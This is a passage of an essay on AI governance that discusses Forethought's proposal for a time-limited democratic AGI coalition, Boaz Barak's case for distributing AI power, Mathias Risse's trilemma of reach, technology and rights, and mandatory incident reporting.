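Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If progress then became fast enough, the project's leaders could disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. To reduce the risk of autocracy, the note favours a project run by a coalition of democratic governments over one run by a company or a single state. Other countries would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The coalition's powers would expire after a fixed period, and its members would then negotiate a permanent arrangement. These views are tentative, and the note doesn't claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

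The fixed period resembles the expiry date of Section 215, but that date worked because the NSA couldn't defy Congress. A project able to disarm every army could ignore its deadline. Sharing control among several governments would make this harder, if none could run the system without the others.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects trying to reach a free society through a period of central control. In *All Watched Over* (2026), posted on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares this approach to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes. He wants people to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, so that no government, company or AI system has a monopoly on intelligence. He argues that the United States lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or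 geniuses.

He accepts that scaling favours larger and more expensive systems, and that concentration could be the default. But he thinks legislators and institutions can still choose how much efficiency and safety to trade for autonomy. In past security scares, he writes, there really were threats, from Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and terrorists in the Snowden period, but in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it.

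The record of the phone programme supports Barak. His examples are weaker guides to dangers that could kill millions at once, because the country survived the spies and terrorists it failed to catch. He sensibly asks for evidence about both the risks and the safeguards, but he doesn't say how many organisations should hold the strongest models or what they should do about pathogens. His argument is strongest on timing. A legislature can require several suppliers and independent access for courts while it is still stronger than any AI company, but if it waits until it no longer is, it may need the companies' permission.

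### Risse's trilemma

The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, asks whether any existing power could manage such a balance. He thinks regulation needs three things at once: the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers (governance reach), jurisdiction over advanced AI and its infrastructure (technological power), and a commitment to human rights that restrains both state and market. China has the first two, but its laws are subordinate to the Communist Party. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly, and Risse also criticises its record on rights. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights of the three but builds very little advanced AI.

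Risse calls this a trilemma, although he says the three conditions don't logically exclude one another. Each power could in principle acquire what it lacks. The trilemma is clearest for other countries, which have to decide how closely to align with each of three flawed models. A Brazilian or Kenyan government that wanted all three conditions, for example, would find no supplier offering them together.

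The Commission's new enforcement powers narrow Europe's gap a little, because developers that want European customers have to answer to the Commission. Risse doubts that this influence does much to change how companies train their models. A country that met all three conditions would also create a new danger, because it would have the strongest AI and firm control over it, and only its commitment to rights would protect its citizens and everyone else.

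Hong Kong shows how quickly such a commitment can fail. In 1997 China promised the city fifty years of its own freedoms. After 23 years, Beijing imposed a national security law that the authorities used to arrest activists, politicians and journalists. Hong Kong had independent courts and a free press, but its institutions couldn't hold a much stronger government to its word.

Risse would like a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI but admits that without a theory of how to achieve it, it is only "a wish". He thinks governments could agree sooner on a fund to help poorer countries govern AI, a ban on exporting mass surveillance, a ban on fully autonomous lethal decisions, and mandatory incident reporting, as in aviation. Incident reporting is the closest of these to current policy, because Triolo's first requirement for the American-Chinese channel is that each government make its own companies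 report.
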